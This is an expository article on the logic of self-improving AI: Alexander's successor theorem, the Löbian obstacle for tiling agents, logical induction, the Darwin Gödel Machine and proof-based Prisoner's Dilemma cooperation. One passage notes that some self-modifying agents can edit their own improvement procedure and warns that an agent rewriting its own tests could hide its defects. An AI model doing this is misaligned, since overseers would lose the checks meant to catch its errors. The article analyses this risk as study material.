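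The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, is closer to the designer Alexander imagines. *Goedel Machines* acknowledges that even with unlimited computing resources, such a machine must ignore improvements that it cannot prove effective. If a Gödel machine in B's position could justify the change to C only by proving that C is truthful, it would have to pass up the change, even though C would be truthful and rank higher.

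### Designers who hide code from each other

Alexander himself describes an exception in which two machines, S and T, design a third machine, U, together. Each writes part of the code and keeps it secret from the other. If S and T trust each other, both may know that U is truthful, but neither knows U's whole program. The theorem then does not apply, and U may rank above both.

This reminded Alexander of the Knight-Darwin law in biology. Charles Darwin had observed that even plants that seem to fertilize only themselves occasionally cross with others. In its modern form, the law rules out an infinite sequence of organisms in which each is the only parent of the next. Alexander derives a version for AI by assuming that a machine's only creator always knows its program. If each machine in an infinite sequence is truthful and its creators know this, then some of the machines must have more than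 one creator.

The exception has a limit. Suppose that a single machine, R, created both S and T, and knows their programs and that both are truthful. If R can work out from this what U's program will be and that U will be truthful, then R totally endorses U. U may then rank above S and T, but it must rank below R, even if S and T hide their code from each other.

Alexander speculates that people who want robust AI might create many different AIs so that these can design others together. People who worry about losing control might instead limit the variety, in the extreme case to a single AI, because the theorem would then constrain its ability to reproduce. But B can build C, and C can build its own successor, without a collaborator. Keeping an AI alone would therefore limit its descendants only if it refused to build anything it could not totally endorse.

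### Successors that learn from data

A successor may also learn things after its creation that its designer never knew. Alexander replies that the successor has made only finitely many observations at any moment, so we could tell the designer exactly what they were and then compare the two machines.

This reply works for the comparison it describes, but the designer has now learned something too. In Alexander's own example of learning, an agent hears from a mathematics professor that ε₀ is an ordinal, trusts the professor, and concludes that a certain program is a notation for ε₀. Suppose that the designer knows no notation beyond ω and that its successor later meets this professor. The successor now ranks above the designer as it was when it built the successor. If we report the conversation to the designer, and the designer still knows that the successor is truthful, it can work out a notation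 for the successor's new measure and rank above it again, but it does so with the professor's help.

For an intelligence explosion, it would be enough for each new machine to surpass all earlier machines as they were when they built their successors, even if it did not surpass an updated version of its designer. The theorem does not rule this out if successors keep learning from people, experiments or other machines. Alexander includes this condition in his abstract for the 2020 paper, where he answers "Not without outside help" to the question of whether an AI can create a more intelligent one.

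### Abilities that the measure leaves out

Alexander compares his measure of intelligence to IQ, which gives people a single score although one person may be better in some ways and worse in others. A machine could likewise be good at solving problems but poor at naming ordinals. He does not claim to have found the one true measure of intelligence, and he suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures.

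If the designer knows arithmetic and totally endorses its successor, it already knows everything the successor knows and at least one thing more. Any measure that ranks machines by their mathematical knowledge, not only Alexander's, will therefore rank the successor below the designer.

But in this theorem, a machine "knows" whatever it would eventually list. If a designer would need a million years to prove a result and its successor only a second, both already know it in this sense. For anyone who wants a new medicine or a working program this year, the successor is far more capable. Good's argument was about machines that design better machines, and designing depends on finding good ideas in a limited time. So even if all the premises of Alexander's argument hold, each machine could be a much better designer than the last.

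### How long a chain can be

The corollary rules out infinite chains but does not limit the length of finite ones. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander constructs families of truthful machines in which each machine knows the program and truthfulness of every machine below it. The construction works for any ordering that a program can list and that has no infinite descent. In one version each machine also knows its own program, and in another each also knows its own truthfulness, like the two machines of the previous section.

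For example, we can number the machines 0, 1, 2 and so on, let each endorse all those with lower numbers, and add a top machine that endorses all of them. A chain can start at the top machine, go to machine number one trillion, and then go down one number at a time. Every chain from the top machine ends, but there is no limit on how long such a chain can be.

Only finitely many machines will have existed by any given date, so the corollary cannot be used to predict when a line of machines would have to stop designing successors, even if every designer totally endorsed the next machine.

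## An agent that must trust the proofs of its successor

A truthful machine can build a successor that ranks above it, as B built C, because it need not know that the successor is truthful. Suppose instead that an agent may act only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. Building a successor is an action, so the agent first needs a proof that the successor will achieve the goal. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued that the agent generally cannot find such a proof, even if the successor reasons exactly as it does. They called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle because it comes from Löb's theorem. They developed the work at workshops of the Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they wanted agents that "tile". *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced their draft, describes these as agents whose decision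 systems approve the construction of very similar agents.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be PA or a stronger system whose axioms a program can list, and let □φ be the arithmetical sentence "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The usual proof relies on three facts about □ called the derivability conditions.

| Condition | Statement | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. | A finite calculation can check any given proof, and T proves the results of such calculations. |
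| D2 | T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). | A proof of φ → ψ, a proof of φ and one more line make a proof of ψ. |
| D3 | T proves □φ → □□φ. | One can carry out the argument for D1 inside T. |

Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. In English, ψ is "if T proves this sentence, then φ". T then proves every line below.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
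|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | This is half of the equivalence. |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | D1, from line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | D2, from line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | D2 again, from line 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → □φ | Line 4, since □ψ implies □□ψ by D3 |
| 6 | □ψ → φ | Line 5 and the supposition □φ → φ |
| 7 | ψ | T proves ψ equivalent to line 6. |
| 8 | □ψ | D1, from line 7 |
| 9 | φ | Lines 6 and 8 |

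Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which states that T is consistent. So if T proved its own consistency, it would prove 0 = 1.

The second theorem survives if we weaken D2. Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, replaces it with two conditions that are together weaker. By condition E, if T proves φ and ψ equivalent, it also proves □φ and □ψ equivalent. By condition C, T proves that □φ and □ψ together imply □(φ ∧ ψ). Let θ be a sentence that T proves equivalent to ¬□θ. The following argument works inside T:

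1. Suppose □θ. By E, □¬□θ. By D3, □□θ.
2. By C, □(□θ ∧ ¬□θ). A contradiction is equivalent to 0 = 1, so by E, □(0 = 1).
3. So if T is consistent, ¬□θ.

If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove ¬□θ and therefore θ. By D1 it would then prove □θ, which contradicts ¬□θ. So the second theorem still applies to an agent that cannot use D2, if the agent can combine two proved sentences into one and recognize equivalent sentences.

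One can get around the theorem by changing what counts as a proof. Rosser's method counts a text as a proof of φ only if no earlier text, in a fixed list of all texts, proves ¬φ. If T is consistent, the same sentences have proofs as before. But T can now show that 0 = 1 has none, because T has a proof that 0 is not 1 and can check the finitely many texts before it. Kurahashi's results imply that this kind of provability violates C or D3. Showing that 0 = 1 has no proof is also not enough for an agent, because a successor that never proves 0 = 1 might still prove that a dangerous action is safe.

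### One decision, step by step

Suppose that agent A controls a water tank that must never overflow. System T contains arithmetic and an exact description of the tank and of A's possible successors. A applies a valve setting only after finding a proof in T that the tank will not overflow if A applies it. A is considering whether to hand the tank over to B, a faster agent that applies one setting and follows the same rule. If B finds nothing better, it closes the inlet, which T proves to be safe. A reasons as follows:

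1. If I hand over to B, B will apply some setting x.
2. B applies x only if T proves "if B applies x, the tank will not overflow".
3. So T proves that sentence.
4. So that sentence is true.
5. B applies x, so the tank will not overflow.

The step from line 3 to line 4 requires A to know that what T proves is true. A can use only what T proves, and by Löb's theorem T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. For the closed inlet, A has a proof that the setting is safe, so it can take the step. For setting 731, A would first have to prove for itself that the setting is safe.

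A could search for all these proofs itself, or run B's program to see which setting B picks, but then A would be doing the work it wanted B to do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts the "Vingean Principle" from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, the principle that a theory of trust must allow for a successor whose choices its designer cannot predict.

A can take the step if B reasons in a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ together with the axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, and build T₂ from T₁ and T₃ from T₂ in the same way. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve another agent that uses T₀. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the general result that each agent can prove its successor's theory is consistent only if that theory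 is weaker than its own.

Starting with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ would allow a million generations, but each could prove less than the one before. People usually want a successor because it can do more.

### An assistant that only proves theorems

The obstacle also arises when the second agent controls nothing. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine M that builds an assistant to search for proofs in M's system. The assistant reports that it has proved φ, a sentence that would permit M to act. M still cannot act until it gets the proof and checks every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. M has the same trouble if it finds for itself a short proof that some astronomically long proof of φ exists.

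One might program M to accept □φ as permission for whatever φ permits. This solves both cases, but Weaver describes two others that it does not solve:

- M might prove "for every n, T proves φ(n)" without being able to prove "for every n, φ(n)". For example, let φ(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If n is not such a code, a finite calculation shows this. If it is, T is inconsistent and proves everything. So T proves that every φ(n) has a proof, but the statement that φ(n) holds for every n is T's consistency.
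- M might prove "φ or □φ" without being able to prove either φ or □φ.

M cannot ignore the words "T proves that" wherever they occur. PA proves the sentence "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves that 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves that" from this sentence leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver adds a predicate for sentences that are *assertible*, meaning that a perfect rational justification for them exists, which need not be a proof in a particular formal system. Under his axioms, every sentence implies that it is assertible. If φ → ψ and φ are assertible, so is ψ, and if φ(n) is assertible for each n, so is "for every n, φ(n)". He leaves out the principle that whatever is assertible is true, because accepting it would mean accepting that all justifications are sound, including any that rely on the principle itself.

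The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. To show this, Weaver adds an axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible, then checks that each proof step leads from assertible sentences to an assertible one. He also changes the agent's rule for acting: if φ permits an action, so does "φ is assertible". M can then act on its assistant's report, because whatever the system proves is assertible. The same rule covers the cases of "for every n" and "φ or □φ".

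One drawback is that the agent must give up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". Every sentence implies its own assertibility, so if L were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts L. The system therefore proves ¬L. If assertibility implied truth, the system could then infer that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L, and so contradict itself. Even without that assumption, excluded middle would let the system prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. Weaver therefore uses intuitionistic logic for these sentences.

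The agent also acts on assertible sentences without being able to prove that they are true. Weaver proves from outside the system that no false sentence of arithmetic is provably assertible, provided the arithmetical axioms are true. Consistent axioms are not enough, as we can see by adding to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The system then proves that 0 = 1 is a theorem, and therefore assertible, and from this that every sentence is assertible. An agent using this system would be permitted to do anything. So the rule is safe only if the agent's programmers chose true axioms, and the agent cannot check whether they did.

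A successor that acts is harder to approve than an assistant, because the first agent must accept in advance every judgement the successor might make. For this case Weaver weakens what an agent has to prove about its goal G. Agent 1 has to prove only that its action makes G assertible to degree κ₁, where degree 1 means "G is assertible", degree 2 means "it is assertible that G is assertible", and so on. Agent 2, the successor, has to prove the same for a degree κ₂ that is one lower, so κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. Agent 1 can reason that agent 2 will take some action that provably makes G assertible to degree κ₂. Whatever is provable is assertible, which adds one degree, so G will be assertible to degree κ₂ + 1, which equals κ₁. Agent 1 may therefore activate agent 2.

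For the series to go on forever, the system needs κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1 and so on without end. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations. If κ₁ were 1,000, agent 1,001 would have degree 0 and could not approve a successor in this way. But the equations are consistent, because any finite set of them has a solution and a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed infinite series of agents in which each justifies activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. One of their constructions likewise replaces the index in T₀, T₁, T₂ with an unspecified number κ. Weaver calls the constructions clever but nonstandard, and doubts that a standard solution exists without a fundamental change to the problem.

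### Beliefs that come in degrees

Löb's proof uses D2 to combine beliefs without loss of confidence. Suppose an agent believes a sentence when it gives the sentence a probability of at least 99%. If it gives 99% to both φ → ψ and φ, it may give only 98% to ψ, which is too low for it to believe ψ. Condition C fails for the same reason. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

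The common logics of all-or-nothing belief have no such protection. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of them, including S4 and the standard belief logic KD45, become inconsistent once the language can express self-referential sentences. KD45, for example, has an axiom that the agent does not believe a contradiction. With self-reference, its other principles imply Löb's theorem, which together with this axiom implies a contradiction. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

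An agent that avoids Löb's theorem may still have no reason to trust its own beliefs. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proposed a principle to address this problem. Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent gives to φ. If P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the agent gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". The agent is then certain of its own probabilities to any degree of precision, though not of their exact values.

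This small imprecision blocks the liar paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "P(L) is less than one half". If P(L) were less than one half, the agent would be certain of this, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were more than one half, the agent would be certain of that, so P(L) would be 0. P(L) is therefore exactly one half. The agent is certain that P(L) is very close to one half but unsure whether it is slightly less.

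Christiano and his co-authors proved that probabilities can obey both this principle and the ordinary laws of probability. But no program can compute such probabilities, even to within a quarter, because it would then give more than one half to every sentence PA proves and less than one half to every sentence PA disproves, and no program can separate those two sets.

### A market in mathematical sentences

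Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, found an algorithm whose probabilities change daily and satisfy the laws of probability only in the limit. They treat the probability of a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. A separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible profit grows without bound. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

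For example, let φₙ be "the nth decimal digit of π is 7", and suppose the market keeps pricing these sentences at 30 cents. About one in ten should be true. A trader that sells one share of each would make about 20 cents a share on average, and could keep doing this forever if it limited its bets carefully. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits.

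The algorithm finds such prices by simulating the traders:

1. It lists all the traders and includes more of them each day.
2. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any trades that could lose more than that.
3. It combines the traders into a single firm, with weights that shrink quickly enough to keep the firm's total possible losses finite.
4. Each day, it looks for prices at which the firm's trades can earn almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

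Such prices exist because the traders must respond continuously to prices. The algorithm can raise the price of φ if the firm is buying and lower it if the firm is selling. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices balances all the sentences at once. The amounts the firm can earn shrink so fast that their total is finite, so no trader in the firm can make unlimited profit.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later prices. Let f(n) be a day after day n, and let F be the statement "on day f(n), the price of φₙ will be above p". On day n, the price of "φₙ and F" is roughly at least p times the price of F. So if the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of φₙ, it now gives φₙ a probability of about 95% or more.

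If this failed again and again, a trader could profit. With p at 0.95, the trader could buy a share of "φₙ and F" and sell 0.95 of a share of F, taking in more than it paid. If F turned out false, both would be worthless and the trader would keep the difference. If F turned out true, the trader would owe 95 cents, but it could sell its share of "φₙ and F" for about the price of φₙ, which is above 95 cents.

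The exact theorem replaces F with a quantity I that is 0 when the later price is at most p, 1 when it is above p + δ, and rises steadily in between. Here δ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. With φₙ counted as 1 if true and 0 if false, and Eₙ standing for the value expected on day n, the theorem is:

Eₙ(φₙ · I) ≳ p · Eₙ(I)

The sign ≳ means that any shortfall of the left side shrinks towards zero as n grows. The gradual threshold is necessary because φₙ could be the sentence "on day f(n), the price of this sentence will be at most p". It is false whenever that price is above p, so no reasoner should trust a high later price for it. Its price settles near p, where I is close to 0, so both sides of the formula are close to 0.

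This is a probabilistic version of the step that A could not take from line 3 to line 4. A logical inductor can rely on a conclusion it expects to reach later, before it knows the reasons. But the theorem is about later stages of the same reasoner, which continues to receive theorems from the same process, so it does not cover a successor with a different design.

The guarantee also holds only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", partly because it uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how soon its good properties appear. An agent deciding on day 5 whether to hand over a water tank gets no useful guarantee about that day's prices. The algorithm does not make decisions either, so the agent would need a separate rule for turning prices into actions.

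Demski and colleagues study such rules. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when it had the chance. They consider agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about one's situation. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan at the start. When its success depends only on its outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers a plan that includes modifying itself, because some plan without self-modification produces the same behaviour and so has the same value.

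Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that plans everything in advance never has to trust a later decision. They also study an agent that makes one decision at a time. To prove that this agent will not modify itself, they first assume that whenever a plan is at least as good as the agent's own, so is each separate action in that plan. They object that trust then comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then look for weaker assumptions, including "Faith in Joint Argmax", which requires the agent to expect its later choice to be about as good as one made jointly with its present choice. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* calculates that a small error in this assumption carries over to the conclusion without growing. So probabilities remove the contradiction, but an agent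 still needs a reason to expect good decisions from its successor.

### When an agent's beliefs are theorems

The Löbian obstacle depends on both parts of the bridging assumption: that the agent's beliefs are the theorems of a formal system, and that it acts only on a proof. An agent that proves theorems but may also act on good evidence can activate B without proving that T's theorems are true.

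*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* questions whether any agent in the physical world could satisfy the assumption. If an agent's goal concerns its environment, its proofs depend on prior probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory. The book considers these priors arbitrary and concludes that the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. In the tank example, T includes an exact description of the tank. A real valve might stick, and a logically valid proof that ignored this could still lead to a flood.

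*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) derives logical limits on AI models that grow over time. Majumdar treats a model's reasoning component as a formal theory, so the argument requires much the same bridging assumption. But Majumdar also allows models to produce answers by random sampling. A sampled answer need not be a theorem of any chosen theory, so Löb's theorem does not determine which answers such a model can give.

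The paper's claim about diminishing returns can be proved without formal logic. If a growing model never loses the ability to solve a task, the share of tasks it solves cannot fall, and it cannot exceed 100%. The improvements must therefore eventually shrink towards zero, though they may be large for a very long time.

### Proving a rewrite or testing it

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine comes closest to satisfying the bridging assumption. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine's proof searcher has to show that a rewrite increases expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. So the machine can be uncertain about the world, but it still needs that proof.

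Some rewrites avoid the obstacle. The machine can justify a faster sorting routine by comparing two running times, without assuming that what its proof system proves is true. But to justify installing a better proof searcher by the further rewrites it will find, the machine has to conclude that those rewrites will be useful because the new searcher will have proved them useful. This inference assumes that what the new searcher proves is true, which is the same kind of premise A needed about B.

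Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement of proof because they considered it impossible to meet in practice. They point out that a new testing tool might help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another. Their system makes changes first and then measures the results.

It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent can change only the program around it. In each round, the system does the following:

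1. It selects a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own performance on a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on the benchmark, starting with 10 tasks and giving more to agents that do well.
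4. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds, adding one new agent in each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, made all the modifications. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from existing software projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot problems. Each benchmark used the same model throughout, so the gains did not come from a stronger model.

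Zhang and colleagues also ran two variants of the system. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements did not help with later modifications. In the other, the system always built on the latest agent instead of choosing from an archive. The full system did better than both, which suggests that the new agents had become better at modifying code as well as at solving benchmark problems.

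In this system, a parent does not need to prove or even believe anything about its offspring, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The system instead assumes that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at improving itself, which may not be true. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), instead guides its search with a measure of an agent's whole line of descendants.

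### Trust that rests on evidence

If A may act on evidence, it can check a sample of B's proofs, compare the results with measurements of real tanks, and conclude that B is very probably right about setting 731. By Löb's theorem, A still cannot prove in T that whatever T proves is true. But if T's arithmetic is PA, that was the safest of the premises A needed, since hardly any mathematician doubts that PA proves only truths. Errors are much more likely in the description of the tank or in B's program.

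When agents trust their successors on evidence rather than proof, small risks add up over many generations. If each agent is 99.9% sure that the next one will keep the original goal, and the risks are independent, the probability that the goal survives 1,000 generations is only about 37%. If the design were proved to tile, one argument would cover every generation and avoid this loss, although the proof's axioms would still have to be true.

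Testing every generation against the same outside standard also limits the loss, at least for the qualities that the tests measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this, since people chose the benchmark and the agents cannot alter the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, however, two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. If an agent could rewrite the tests as well, a defect in its judgement could affect both its successor and the test meant to catch the defect.

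Testing also requires that someone can undo a failure. The Darwin Gödel Machine can return to an older coding agent in its archive if a new one performs badly. But if A hands over the tank permanently, it cannot take the tank back when B makes a mistake, so A's evidence has to come from trials run before B has control.

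## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from approving a successor merely because the successor acts on proofs, but it also lets two programs cooperate when each will do so only after proving that the other will. There is no need to ask whether these programs' beliefs resemble the theorems of a formal system, because programmers write them to act only on proofs.

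The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D), and the table gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both therefore defect, each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

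Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. In 1988, J. V. Howard described a program that cooperates exactly when the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and they form what Moshe Tennenholtz later called a program equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program. But if someone adds a comment to the code of one copy, both copies defect.

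A program could instead run the opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs of this kind would simulate each other forever. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a fix in which each program has a small probability of acting without simulating, so that the chain of simulations ends.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because there is a short proof that CooperateBot does so. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

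FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is harder to predict. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so one might expect both searches to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and none got it right at first.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft, that the two programs cooperate. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1", and let □ mean "PA proves".

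1. If PA proves A, FairBot 2 finds the proof and cooperates. PA can verify this from the code, so PA proves □A → B. In the same way, it proves □B → A.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.
4. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The water-tank agent could not take the step □φ → φ. In this game, the programmers have written code that guarantees it for one particular φ, so φ is provable by Löb's theorem.

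If PA proves only truths about what programs do, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player who faces FairBot can therefore get at most 2, and gets 2 by submitting FairBot. So two FairBots are a program equilibrium. But two DefectBots are also an equilibrium, so the theorem does not show that players will submit FairBot.

### Working out a match with provability logic

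In provability logic, FairBot's rule is to cooperate with X exactly when □(X cooperates with FairBot). Barasz and colleagues define a class of programs, *modal agents*, whose rules depend only on what is provable about the opponent's actions towards them and towards simpler modal agents. Provability logic determines the result of every match between two modal agents, and two of the co-authors wrote a program that calculates it.

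One way to do the calculation is to fill in a table with levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □φ counts as true if φ is true at every earlier level. Level 0 has no earlier levels, so every □φ counts as true there. After finitely many levels the entries stop changing, and the final entries show what the programs do. The early levels describe what would hold if PA were inconsistent, or if PA were consistent but proved itself inconsistent, and so on. None of this is the case, so the early entries can be ignored.

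PrudentBot is a more demanding program than FairBot. It cooperates with an opponent exactly when it passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA together with the axiom Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The table shows its match with FairBot.

| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot against PrudentBot | PrudentBot against FairBot |
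|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C |
| 2 and above | D | C | C |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where everything counts as provable. From level 1 on, it defects, because DefectBot defected at level 0. PrudentBot's second test may assume Con(PA), which is false at level 0, so the test ignores that level. FairBot passes the test because it defects against DefectBot at every other level. PrudentBot and FairBot then each cooperate at a given level if the other has cooperated at every earlier one. Both cooperate at level 0 and therefore at every later level, so they cooperate with each other.

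If the second test used PA alone, it would include level 0, so PrudentBot would defect from level 1 on and FairBot from level 2 on.

When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, it fails to find the second proof, so it defects and earns 3 points, while FairBot earns only 2 against the same opponent. Barasz and colleagues think defection is the right response to something that would cooperate no matter what one did. They give the example of a cold virus, which "cooperates" with the person it infects by not mutating into something worse, though nobody would repay it by infecting their friends.

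PrudentBot needs its test about DefectBot to distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent considers only what its opponent does towards it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. CooperateBot provably cooperates too, so the agent cannot tell the two apart and must cooperate with both.

No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

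### What changes when the search must stop

FairBot as defined so far may search forever. Critch considers FairBot_k, which searches proofs of up to k characters and defects if none shows that the opponent cooperates. The notation □_k φ means "φ has a proof of at most k characters".

Löb's theorem is false if we replace □ with □_k. Let P be the sentence "two copies of FairBot_10 cooperate". No proof of P fits into 10 characters, so both copies defect and P is false. PA can prove that P has no such proof by checking every short text, so it proves □_10 P → P. If Löb's theorem held for □_10, PA would prove P, even though P is false.

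The proof of P that Löb's argument produces may be longer than the limit. Critch solves this by proving one general statement about every k, and this proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only a few lines that contain the number k, and a number as large as a million has only 20 digits in binary. As k grows, the limit therefore grows much faster than the proof.

The result is Critch's *parametric bounded Löb's theorem*. Let S be the proof system, p(k) a formula about the number k, and f a computable function that grows fast enough. If S proves that □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a number k̂ such that S proves p(k) for every k greater than k̂. For two copies of FairBot_k, p(k) is the statement that both cooperate, and f(k) is k.

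The theorem makes several assumptions about the length of proofs:

- S can write the number k in roughly log k symbols. In the basic notation of PA, a proof that mentioned k would already be longer than k.
- Proofs can introduce abbreviations, so a long expression has to appear in full only once.
- Proving that a proof exists does not take too long. If φ has a proof of n characters, S can prove this fact in at most E(n) characters, and S can itself prove the implication from □_n φ to □_{E(n)} □_n φ.
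- f(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of E(c·log k), for every constant c.

Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical theorem provers. Then f(k) only needs to grow faster than log k, and k itself grows much faster than that.

The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem but also keeps track of how long the proofs are. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

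1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. S can prove that this proof exists, in at most E(g(k)) characters. Together the two proofs yield a proof of p(k), which for large k has fewer than f(k) characters.
2. By the theorem's hypothesis, p(k) is then true. So S has proved, for all large k, that p(k) holds if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. This is ψ(k) itself.
3. The proof of this general statement has a fixed length. So for each large k, ψ(k) has a proof of roughly log k characters, which is less than g(k).
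4. By line 2, p(k) is true.

Critch also covers two programs that are not copies of each other and have different proof-search limits, m and n. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and must extend its search by an amount that depends on the length of the other's code. If m and n are both above some threshold, both programs cooperate. A journal version of the work appeared in 2019.

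### What Lean has checked

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) wrote out the theory in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only after checking every step. It replaced Critch's unspecified system with PA plus two constants, which stand for the actions C and D, and an axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

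Critch had to assume a bound on E(n), but for this system they proved that E(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. Though much weaker than Critch's estimate, this bound is enough because k eventually exceeds any power of its logarithm. Its proof takes up about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines of Lean. Language-model agents wrote most of the code. Lean checks every proof the same way, regardless of who wrote it, so readers need to trust only the checker, the underlying software library and ten definitions.

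Duclaux and colleagues prove without further assumptions that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate for every sufficiently large k. They call the program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also examine all 78 pairings among twelve programs and settle 69.

One of these results answers a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open in 2022. CupodBot defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The axioms treat the two action constants alike, so exchanging them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. Exchanging C and D throughout two programs therefore reverses the action each takes against the other. This exchange turns FairBot_k into CupodBot_k and vice versa, so they take opposite actions when they play each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates,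 whatever k is.

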